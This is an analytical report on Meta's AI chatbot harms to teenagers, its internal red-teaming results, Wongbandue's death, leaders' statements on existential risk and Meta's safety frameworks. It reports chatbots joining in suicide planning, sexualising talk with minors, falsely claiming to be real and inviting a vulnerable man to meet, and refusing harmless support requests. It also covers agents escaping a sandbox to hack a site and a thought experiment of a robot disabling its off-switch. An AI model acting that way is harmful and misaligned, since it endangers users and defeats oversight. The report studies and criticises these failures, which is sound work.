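ParentsTogether Action's *Meta AI chatbots present grooming and sexual exploitation risks* (2025) describes a very small test in which a researcher at the nonprofit posed as a 14-year-old and Meta AI encouraged her to go on a date with an adult. A test by one person cannot establish how often this happens, but the result is consistent with the other findings.

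### Common Sense Media's assessment

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, ran a broader test with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and released the results in August 2025. Testers used accounts that listed a teenager's age on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. They raised a standard set of sensitive subjects, including self-harm, eating disorders, sex, drugs and hate speech, and judged whether the chatbot recognized the danger and offered suitable help.

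Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* rates the product an unacceptable risk for teenagers. In one conversation the chatbot joined the user in planning a suicide. In others it recommended weight-loss influencers to a tester who had described clear signs of an eating disorder. A memory feature made this worse. It stored the tester's falling weight but not that she loved her sister or liked history class, and the chatbot brought up the weight again in later conversations. Some AI characters claimed to have seen the tester in a school hallway. Meta AI also turned away some harmless requests for emotional support, which suggests its filters reacted more to certain words than to the user's meaning.

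The only overall figure comes from *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), presented to a Senate subcommittee in September. Torney, who directs the nonprofit's AI programs, said that only about one in five conversations triggered an appropriate crisis response when prompts clearly contained self-harm or suicide content.

Torney did not say how many conversations the figure was based on, so its precision is unclear. If 4 of 20 conversations went well, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. If 40 of 200 did, the range would be 15% to 26%. Even 42% would be a poor result for a product that Meta offered to 13-year-olds.

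According to the assessment, the problem with sexual content "has not been entirely fixed", although Meta AI had become much better at filtering it for teenage accounts. Torney told the senators that the problem "has not been fixed" and did not mention the improvement. The assessment is the better guide, and it suggests that the changes Meta made after the newspaper's investigation had some effect.

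Common Sense Media was also campaigning for Meta to shut minors out of its AI companions, so it stood to benefit from striking examples. But Torney said The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results. The AI Incident Database's *Meta AI on Instagram Reportedly Facilitated Suicide and Eating Disorder Roleplay* (2025) lists the case with a note that the evidence comes from structured testing, not from confirmed harm to an identified user.

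### Meta's own red-teaming report

Meta's testers put numbers on the problem in an internal report of 6 June 2025. They had been red teaming a chatbot to see whether it would break Meta's content rules, and recorded these failure rates:

- 66.8% for child sexual exploitation
- 63.6% for sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate
- 54.8% for suicide and self-harm

Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, discussed the report in court in February 2026 as an expert witness in New Mexico's case against Meta. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from his engineering school, NYU Tandon, refers to internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time.

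Meta and McCoy disagree about whether the tested product was ever released. Meta says that because of these results it never launched the product, while McCoy described the figures as outcomes of the deployed product. If Meta is right, the report reflects well on the company, because testers found serious faults and it held the product back, which it had not done with Galactica. But if McCoy is right, teenagers were using a chatbot that Meta knew would fail more than half of such tests. A record of which version the testers used, and whether Meta ever released it, would show which account is correct.

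Even if Meta's account is correct, the chatbots it had already released were not safe. The Wall Street Journal and Common Sense Media both tested products that teenagers could use and found failures on sex and self-harm. The employee's note about red teaming was also written before the June report. But these findings don't show that the released chatbots failed at the rates Meta measured. Common Sense Media's one-in-five figure implies a failure rate of about 80% for crisis responses, higher than Meta's 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Common Sense Media counted a missing offer of help as a failure, while Meta's testers checked for violations of content rules.

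### What a failure rate under attack means

Red teamers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, and most people never type anything like them, so a rate of 66.8% does not mean that two-thirds of conversations with the chatbot went wrong.

How often a chatbot fails across all users depends partly on how common risky conversations are. Suppose the chatbot fails in 66.8% of conversations that contain prompts like the testers' on child sexual exploitation, as it did in red-teaming. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such prompts, it will fail in about 67 of every million conversations, or 0.0067%. If one in 100 does, it will fail in 6,680, or 0.67%. Meta could estimate from its logs how common these conversations are, but outsiders cannot.

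The reported failure rate also depends on how testers count failures. For example, testers might make each request five times and record a failure if any of the five answers is forbidden. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer one time in five and the attempts are independent, the chance of five proper answers in a row is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the testers would report a failure rate of about 67%. A user who asked five times would face the same odds, but one who asked once would have a 20% chance of getting a forbidden answer.

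An average over all users can mislead in the other direction. A teenager who tells a chatbot about wanting to die may write much the same words as a tester, without trying to attack it. If one conversation in 1,000 is like this, a million conversations will include 1,000 of them, and a failure rate of 54.8% would mean 548 bad answers. That is about 0.05% of all conversations, but more than half of those in which a good answer mattered most. If the testers' prompts were ordinary pleas and not elaborate tricks, the failure rate for suicide and self-harm in Meta's report may therefore be closer to what a vulnerable user would experience than Meta's complaint about contrived testing suggests.

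### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

One of the two Reuters articles of August 2025 was about a real user, Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey. He had had a stroke at 68 and had recently begun getting lost in his own neighborhood. His family had made appointments to have him examined for dementia. On Facebook Messenger he became infatuated with "Big sis Billie", an AI character that Meta itself had made.

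Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. It assured him that it was real, proposed meeting in person, and gave him a New York address and a door code. Horwitz told Hendrix that only the chatbot had pushed directly for physical romance. On 25 March 2025 Wongbandue packed a suitcase and said he was going to visit a friend. His family spent the day trying to keep him at home and called the police. He left that evening, fell, and suffered fatal injuries to his head and neck. His family learned only afterwards that the friend was a chatbot.

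The case shows that a Meta chatbot could claim to be real and invite a vulnerable person to meet in ordinary use, without a reporter steering it. In The Wall Street Journal's tests, a character posing as a high school student had also proposed meeting a reporter at a real café within six blocks of the reporter's location. Meta's written standards did not prohibit either the claim or the invitation.

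Meta's responsibility for the death is harder to judge. Wongbandue probably would not have made the trip without the invitation, but the fall was an accident, and his illness made both the trip and the fall more likely. Horwitz said there was unquestionably a lot of bad luck. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX center pointed out that harm of this kind comes from what people go on to do in the real world. The causal link to the chatbot is therefore usually complex, which makes legal liability difficult to establish.

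One death also cannot show how often such things happen. This one became known because the family found the messages and chose to talk to a reporter. Others may have gone unnoticed, and nobody has counted the lonely people who got some comfort from a character and came to no harm. But a company with billions of users has to care about rare events, because a fault that seriously harms one user in ten million would harm ten people among 100 million.

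Meta's warning that its chatbots may be inaccurate did not help here. Mahari doubted that a one-line notice would ever be enough, partly because a chatbot can contradict it, as this one did. He also worried that lawmakers would focus on age checks and leave adults with little protection.

### How Meta changed teenagers' access

Most of Meta's changes concern teenagers, and the first restriction came before any of the published tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg initially vetoed a proposal to limit companion chatbots to older teenagers. Late in 2024, after more senior executives joined the lobbying, he agreed to ban accounts registered to teenagers from using user-made characters, the Journal reported. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment still listed user-made characters among those that teenagers could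 talk to, so the ban may not have worked as intended.

At the end of August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters articles, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots to avoid conversations with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance. Communicate's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny* reports that the company acknowledged it had allowed these topics until then.

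Common Sense Media tested Meta AI again on 12 September, and Torney told the senators that its researchers could still get harmful answers like the earlier ones. In one exchange, Meta AI responded warmly when a tester with a 14-year-old's account praised a laxative and talked of recommending it to friends. Torney gave no new failure rate. Two weeks is not long for retraining, but according to Torney, Meta had repeatedly said that it had fixed the problems. Torney also complained that only Meta's crisis communications staff, and not its product safety staff, had contacted the nonprofit after it shared its original findings. Common Sense Media had given Meta only two business days' notice before publishing.

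In October 2025 Meta previewed controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters or block particular characters. GenAI's leaders had refused such controls in 2024. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Will Allow Parents To Block AI Chatbots For Teens*, parents would also get information on the topics their children discussed, but teenagers would keep full access to the Meta AI assistant.

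Common Sense Media's next test, again with the Stanford laboratory, covered Meta's assistant and three other chatbots. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, 2025), published in November, found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. It still rated the overall risk unacceptable because they consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions, which, according to Common Sense Media (2025), affect 20% of young people. The improvement is the best outside evidence that Meta's retraining had worked to some extent, although the other chatbots had improved too.

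In January 2026, days before the New Mexico trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide. The block would cover users who had given a teenager's birthdate and those whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. Meta said the suspension would last until it had built new characters that had parental controls and kept to subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. The timing suggests that the trial played a part, but the restriction was much stronger than the earlier ones. It blocked access to the characters instead of relying on their training to prevent flirting, so the protection depends on how well Meta estimates ages.

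Meta's later measures deal mainly with the assistant:

- April 2026: Parents who supervise a teenager's account can see the topics of the teenager's questions to the assistant within Meta's apps.
- July 2026: Meta starts alerting supervising parents when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Software flags the conversation and a person reviews it first.
- October 2026: Meta extends parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents see the topics of the past seven days but not the conversations, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, explains. They can also choose a stricter content setting.

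The July announcement, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), adds that Meta trained the assistant to steer away from sexual and romantic conversations with teenagers by default. Meta had asked more than 75 clinicians to review answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. The announcement quotes a psychologist who praised the rigor of the review but does not say how many answers the clinicians found acceptable. Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services about users at imminent risk of suicide, including adults.

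Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called the alerts a step in the right direction but advised skepticism. Its *Statement on Meta AI teen self-harm alerts to supervising parents* cited the group's earlier finding that two-thirds of the safety tools for teenagers' Instagram accounts were ineffective or did not exist. Those tools were not for chatbots, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a feature works because Meta has announced it. The alerts and topic lists help only teenagers whose parents have turned on supervision.

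A New Mexico court order of August 2026 includes safeguards for AI chatbots as well as rules for Facebook and Instagram, according to Hay, Knauth and Jones. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) explains that the judge was deciding whether those two platforms were a public nuisance, so the chatbot safeguards are part of the remedy for a broader finding. They would apply only to children in New Mexico. Meta has no deadline for introducing them, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

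As of December 2026, teenagers can still use the Meta AI assistant, with more supervision than in 2025. Their access to AI characters still appears to be suspended, since none of Meta's announcements through October restored it. No outside group seems to have published a repeat of the 2025 tests since Common Sense Media's November assessment, so the public has only Meta's claims about how well the newer safeguards work. It would not be difficult for Common Sense Media to send its original prompts from new teenage accounts, publish the number of conversations this time, and include some accounts on which a tester posing as a 14-year-old had signed up as an adult.

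## What Meta's leaders have said about existential risk

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complained about public statements by the leaders of Facebook's AI group. LeCun was the most outspoken of these leaders in playing down existential risk, and Zuckerberg and Clegg made the same case more calmly. LeCun and Clegg have since left Meta. In November 2026, Wang, who leads its superintelligence work, warned that people could lose control of AI.

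### LeCun's argument

LeCun's best-known remarks are short and rude, which makes his case look weaker than it is. Across his essays, posts and interviews, it has four parts:

1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.
2. Today's language models are far from human ability.
3. Engineers can build more capable systems around fixed objectives and guardrails.
4. If a design turns out to be unsafe, nobody will deploy it.

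Each of these would remove much of the danger if it were true, so the pessimists need an answer to all four.

LeCun made the point about domination most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors, whose intelligence helped them gain status and have more offspring. Machines, they argued, have no such history. In 2023 LeCun wrote on Twitter that it was "preposterous" to think intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over, since "they would have to be specifically designed to do so".

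LeCun has an equally low opinion of current models. According to PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*, The Wall Street Journal asked him in 2024 whether people should fear the future of AI, and he answered, "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S." He added that AI was dumber than a cat. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he still considered large language models a dead end.

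This part of LeCun's case has held up worst. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those exceptions matter because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so models that excel at both could speed up work on their successors long before they understand the physical world as well as a cat does.

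LeCun agrees with the pessimists that language models are hard to control. He proposes a different kind of system that would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the plan that best meets its objectives overall. Engineers would set these objectives, some describing the task and others serving as guardrails for every task.

Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee in a crowded kitchen. Pushing through the crowd takes 10 seconds and walking around it takes 14. If each second adds one penalty point and bumping into a person adds 1,000, pushing through totals 1,010 points and walking around totals 14, so the robot takes the lower total and walks around. It doesn't need goodwill to behave well, and engineers can read the list of penalties, which they can't do with a language model's weights.

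LeCun considers safe deployment an ordinary engineering problem. He said in Seoul that, with suitable standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also expects progress to be gradual and spread across many fields, so that no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and rule over people. Engineers would then have time to find and fix faults, as they did with aircraft.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky in April 2023

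LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter a month after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. LeCun said that Yudkowsky's scaremongering was hurting people. He also urged calm, saying that society already lives with corporations, which are more capable than any one person, and regulates them through law.

Yudkowsky replied that humans "scale very poorly". He doubted that all of Meta's employees put together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. A 1999 chess game offers some support for this, because the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat a team of thousands who voted on each move over the internet. But a thousand people can build far more cars than one person, so a corporation is superhuman in the amount of work it does. It is much less clearly superhuman at finding a loophole or a strategy that nobody else has thought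 of, which is what people fear from a superintelligence.

The history of corporate law is not very reassuring either. The East India Company raised armies and ruled much of India before the British government took over. Lawmakers learned from such failures and wrote better rules, but the pessimists expect no second chance with a superintelligence.

When LeCun brought up the effect of such warnings on young people, Yudkowsky answered that LeCun held a senior post at Facebook, which had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. The reply shows that critics were already connecting Meta's record with teenagers to its leaders' views on extinction, two years before Reuters published the chatbot rules. It has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

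In some remarks that spring, LeCun seemed to say that there was no threat. He called a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, "utterly impossible". In others, he seemed to mean that people would see a threat coming and stop. He wrote that without a halfway credible design, people were "discussing the sex of angels". At worst, he said, "we won't figure out a good way to make them safe" and so will not deploy them.

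The view that people will see the threat and stop is closer to the pessimists' view than it sounds. Anyone who holds it has good reason to support tests that would reveal a danger and institutions that could halt a project, while someone who denies there is any threat has no reason to prepare. People who hold this view disagree with the pessimists about how much warning there would be and whether a company like Meta would act on it.

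LeCun also thought his view was the common one among experts. In a Facebook discussion that spring with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he said that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, thought AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause, and that Hinton had called human extinction "not inconceivable". According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), by October 2026 LeCun was the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned.

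### What the pessimists reject in LeCun's case

Pessimists accept that a machine need not want power for its own sake, but they think it would seek power anyway as a means to almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who is worried about AI but is not one of the MIRI pessimists, gave LeCun an example in a public debate on Facebook in 2019. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone nearby will switch it off, so it will succeed 95% of the time. If it can disable that person first, it will succeed every time. The robot will therefore disable the person, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

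LeCun answered that it would be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. His argument about domination therefore depends on his argument about guardrails, because a machine without evolved drives is harmless only if its designers have given it all the right guardrails.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss LeCun's guardrails under the name "submissive" AI in their book and on a page of its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They complain that the main presentation of the idea has too few specifics to criticize easily. They also argue that developers cannot make an AI care about guardrails any more than they can make it care about a wonderful future, because training shapes how an AI behaves while it is weak but does not settle what it will pursue once it is far more capable. They compare this to human tastes, which led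 our ancestors to fairly healthy meals on the savanna but lead people to Oreos now that factories can make them.

This objection is stronger against chatbots than against LeCun's proposal. His engineers would write the guardrails into the system instead of hoping it learns them in training. But the robot in the kitchen still has to predict whether a plan will hurt someone, and it would learn to do so from data. If it fails to recognize a child behind a door as a person, the penalty of 1,000 points will not apply. The world model's learned weights could therefore contain hidden faults too. Nobody has yet built a highly capable system of LeCun's type, so neither side has test results to cite.

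Yudkowsky and Soares have better evidence against the claim that nobody will deploy an unsafe design. They quote LeCun saying in 2023 that language models were "very difficult to control and steer", so they were not the type of system "we are going to give agency to". LeCun also said that companies would never connect such systems to the internet and let them act freely. By 2025, the industry was selling language models as agents that act for their users. One model, Truth Terminal, could post freely on Twitter. LeCun was right that language models were hard to control but wrong about what companies would do with them.

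In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face after getting out of a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the outside world. LeCun told Forlini he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents had done what people asked and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable and said many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

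LeCun may well be right about the cause, but a preventable accident at a leading company is what the pessimists mean by civilizational inadequacy. If developers with billions of dollars cannot build a decent sandbox, it is hard to be confident that they would build LeCun's guardrails properly or recognize an unsafe design before deploying it.

### Clegg and the "quite stupid" models

Clegg avoided the question of what a superintelligence would do. In July 2023, the day after Meta released Llama 2, he told BBC radio that the hype had run ahead of the technology. He said the warnings of existential risk were mostly about models that did not exist, while the ones Meta was releasing were in many ways "quite stupid".

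Clegg's description of Llama 2 was reasonable, and it holds up as a defense of that release. It does not address Yudkowsky's position, which has always been about much stronger systems. Clegg's job was to deal with governments, which in mid-2023 were considering whether to regulate open models. He was right that the danger lay with a later generation of models, but telling governments so was also convenient for Meta, because it left open who would decide when that generation had arrived.

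### Zuckerberg from 2017 to 2025

Zuckerberg used to be nearly as scornful as LeCun. In a Facebook broadcast in July 2017, he answered a question prompted by Elon Musk's warnings. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

By June 2023 Zuckerberg was saying that superintelligence might one day force Meta to rethink open release. He gave a fuller argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter Meta published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He distinguished unintentional harm, which nobody running the AI wanted, from intentional harm by people who misuse it. Unintentional harm included bad health advice and the more futuristic fear that a model might copy itself or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment. He argued that open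 models should be safer against unintentional harm because more people can examine them. His answer to misuse was that large institutions would have more computing power than individual wrongdoers.

Zuckerberg gave existential risk a small place in his argument. Outside scrutiny helps find faults, but not those that appear only in much stronger models.

Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence" was more urgent. He called the rest of the decade "the decisive period for determining the path this technology will take", according to *Zuckerberg claims ‘superintelligence is now in sight’* (2025). He warned that superintelligence might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". He presented Meta as the company that would give it to individuals, and said others wanted to automate all valuable work. He also acknowledged new safety concerns and said that Meta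 would have to be careful about what it made open source. This was a clear change from his position in 2017, although the threat he described at most length was economic.

### The 2026 manifesto

Zuckerberg spent much of the summer of 2026 arguing against gloom about AI. In July, Meta launched an advertising campaign with the line "Call us optimists", as Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes. Within one week he also released an open letter, wrote a Wall Street Journal opinion piece and gave The New York Times an interview, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026). He made his full argument on 10 August in a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

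In the essay's section on existential risk, Zuckerberg grants that AI might gain enough power that at worst it "puts humanity in peril". His solution is to have many systems keep one another in check, whereas LeCun wants to control a system through its design.

Zuckerberg reasons that people have conflicting values, so no single AI could be good to everyone. Even if one all-powerful system were successfully aligned, it would impose somebody's values on everyone else. He thinks it would be safer for billions of people to have their own agents, which would compete with and limit each other as people and businesses do. For example, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. By this logic, the most dangerous thing an AI company can do is train a powerful model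 and keep it to itself, even in the name of safety.

The pessimists agree with much of this, including that it would be terrible for one company to control a superintelligence. But they do not believe that anyone knows how to make an AI loyal to its user, and AIs that all secretly worked for themselves would not balance each other in their users' favor.

Zuckerberg answers that people will not adopt agents they cannot trust. He writes that if billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, then "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This is the weakest step in the essay, because it treats people's trust as proof that the agents deserve it. Thongbue Wongbandue, for example, trusted the chatbot that invited him to New York. Billions of users would also trust a capable system that behaved well only until it no longer needed to.

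Zuckerberg is more candid in the section on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI develops a better version of itself, which develops a still better one, and so on. He says any lab that refuses to let its AI do this will fall behind. He therefore says labs should give self-improvement enough computing power to stay competitive and commit "the significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals.

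Reserving most computing power for the public would protect people only if their agents quickly got the same improvements as a self-improving system. Zuckerberg supposes that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware. If it had 10% of the world's computing power, its share would then be worth 1,000 units to everyone else's 90. Even 1% would be enough to match the other 99%. He sees the danger and hopes that several labs would reach this point at about the same time, but he admits there may be no way to expect such systems to be benevolent. He also writes that a self-improving AI is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", a claim LeCun would never have accepted.

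*Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column in the newsletter Platformer, criticizes Zuckerberg for turning safety into a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control the systems. It also objects that he has no answer to a disaster that people cannot learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. For biological weapons, Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of cures, and adjusting the strategy if harmful examples emerge. That policy is sensible for harms that start small, but it would be useless if the first example killed a large part of humanity.

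The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of the rivals whose warnings Zuckerberg was attacking. Other critics had no such connection. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI, pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought it could control "something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) also quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter for security but complained that a world in which everyone used Meta's AI would benefit only Meta.

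### The slowdown debate and Wang's warning

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, but Zuckerberg declined. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a pace that lets it train models safely. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, without first asking competitors to do the same.

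He also expected customers to enforce safety. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote in the post (discussed in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). This gives companies a reason to fix faults that users notice and dislike, but a much weaker one when the victims are other people, as in a cyberattack, or when users enjoy the product's worst feature. Later that month, however, Zuckerberg said that companies could pause development on their own over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

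Some of the people under him go further. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development. Platformer reported that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was one of them.

Wang took the risk of losing control of AI seriously before he joined Meta. In March 2025, while still running Scale AI, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the researcher who had criticized Meta over Galactica, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper treats a superintelligence that escapes human control as a threat to national security.

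On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Wang concluded that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He found it hard to imagine that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over an AI a thousand times as capable as humans in every field (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

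He also criticized his own industry for "a particular form of lazy thinking", the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is to make it safe. He said society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports that liberal and conservative commentators both took the post as a warning. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, wanted elected officials to stop the labs from handing over control. Wang then defended Meta's safety work, citing the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's position on computing power.

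Wang's warning does not openly contradict Zuckerberg's essay, because Zuckerberg also wants limits on self-improvement. In an October interview, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), the two had explained why they think superintelligence belongs with billions of people. They differ in how confident they sound. In August, Zuckerberg was surprised that so many AI developers talked of doom, and three months later Wang, his chief AI officer, sounded much like them.

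### Whether "dismissal" still describes Meta

"Dismissal" fairly describes what Zuckerberg said in 2017 and most of what LeCun has said since. It describes Clegg less well, because he dismissed only the danger of particular models. It no longer describes Meta's leaders at the end of 2026. Zuckerberg writes that AI could endanger humanity, and Wang doubts that people could control AI that improved itself without limits.

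Meta's leaders now disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies should not build a superintelligence at all with present methods. Zuckerberg wants to build it, spread it widely and avoid any policy that delays American releases by even a month. Wang says the present path is not inevitable, but he leads one of the teams following it, at a company that expects to spend at least $135 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. The pessimists may find this worse than LeCun's position, because LeCun does not think he is building something that could escape human control.

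### What the statements reveal about belief

LeCun's and Zuckerberg's statements about existential risk may reflect Meta's business interests. PC Gamer wrote in 2024 that LeCun's attitude was what one would expect from a firm with "so much skin in the AI game". The same suspicion applies to Zuckerberg's essay. Platformer noted that the essay's policy proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests, including faster construction of data centers and legal protection for training models on the output of stronger ones. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's AI.

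A commercial interest in an opinion does not alone prove the opinion insincere, since people often work for companies whose outlook they already share. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company, and a year later he is at least as dismissive of existential risk as before. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and called Amodei "deluded". He had taken much the same view in 2019. Being paid by Meta clearly does not explain his opinion, though he still has a commercial reason to call language models a dead end and his own approach controllable, because his new company, AMI Labs, is building the kind of system he proposes in their place.

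It is harder to tell whether Wang is sincere. A warning that superintelligence is about to arrive can also advertise a company that is building it. But his warning led prominent people to demand that politicians restrain Meta and its competitors, a serious drawback if he only wanted publicity. His 2025 paper suggests that he means what he says, since he wrote it before he had Meta's models to promote.

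Zuckerberg's views have changed the most, and they have usually suited Meta's position at the time. He argued for open models when Meta was behind OpenAI and Google, and for personal agents when Meta had one to sell. He may have sincerely believed both arguments, but his essays are weak evidence of what he would do if safety became expensive. The Muse delay would be better evidence if safety was the reason for it, because delays cost money. Meta says the reason was safety and security, but products are late for many reasons, and only Meta has the records.

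Internal documents could reveal more about the views of Meta's leaders. The New Mexico exhibits included an email in which Clegg worried about teenagers and sexualized chatbots, a concern outsiders would never have guessed from his public role. No comparable record of the leaders' internal discussions about existential risk seems to have come out.

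## Meta's written safety commitments and outsiders' grades

The pessimists' second premise fails if Meta is careless with flirtatious chatbots but strict about models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Meta has made written promises about severe risks since 2024, and in April 2026 it began publishing test results that people can compare with those promises.

In May 2024 Meta and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and to define what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit.

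### How the 2025 framework worked

Meta's framework (2025) listed six catastrophic outcomes. Three involved computers: automated break-ins at well-defended companies, automated attacks through unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three involved chemical and biological weapons, ranging from known weapons in the hands of people with little skill to new biological weapons made by experts.

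An outcome had to meet four conditions to get on the list. Meta had to be able to describe a plausible path to it, the damage had to be devastating, it had to be impossible to cause with existing tools, and the effects had to be immediate or irreversible. The third condition resembles the marginal risk test that researchers applied to LLaMA.

For each outcome Meta wrote "threat scenarios", which describe how someone might bring it about. Suppose Meta trains a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. The relevant scenario is an automated attack on a company with fully patched software and strong login checks, for much less than criminals would charge. Under the 2025 framework, Meta would have proceeded roughly like this:

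1. Meta compares the model with similar ones to work out what abilities to expect.
2. It tests an early version for the skills the attack requires, such as solving hacking puzzles as well as a professional. If the model fails, training continues.
3. If the model passes, Meta tests whether it can carry out the attack. Suppose it gets into the network but needs an expert to find and steal the valuable data. That is significant help but not a complete attack, so Meta rates the model "high" risk. Only a core research team may use it, and Meta does not release it unless safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate".
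4. Suppose instead that the model completes the attack, that nobody could do so without it, and that Meta has no adequate safeguard. The model is then a "critical" risk. Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the disaster. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and tests the model again, which can lower the rating to "high". If it finds none, development stays on hold.

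An unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. The framework had no numerical pass marks because Meta thought the science of testing was not yet good enough to support them.

Step 4 allowed Meta to change the test after a model had failed it. Meta had a legitimate reason to allow this, since a model that completes one stage of an attack may not make the disaster possible. But Meta alone would have judged whether the remaining barrier was real.

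The word "uniquely" was a bigger weakness. Meta rated a model critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. If a competitor's model could already enable the same scenario, Meta's could not be rated critical, however dangerous it was. Each additional release may add little risk then. But Meta was behind its rivals in 2025, and under this rule a company even slightly behind would never have to stop.

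The framework also left out loss of control, and it mentioned deception by models only as something that could make tests unreliable. Meta said the narrow scope kept it from spreading its efforts over "theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. LeCun and Clegg had been making a similar argument in public.

### What changed in 2026

Meta replaced this document on 7 April 2026. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has the same three risk levels but changes both what puts a model in each level and what Meta then does:

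| Risk level | 2025: what triggers it | 2025: action | 2026: what triggers it | 2026: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
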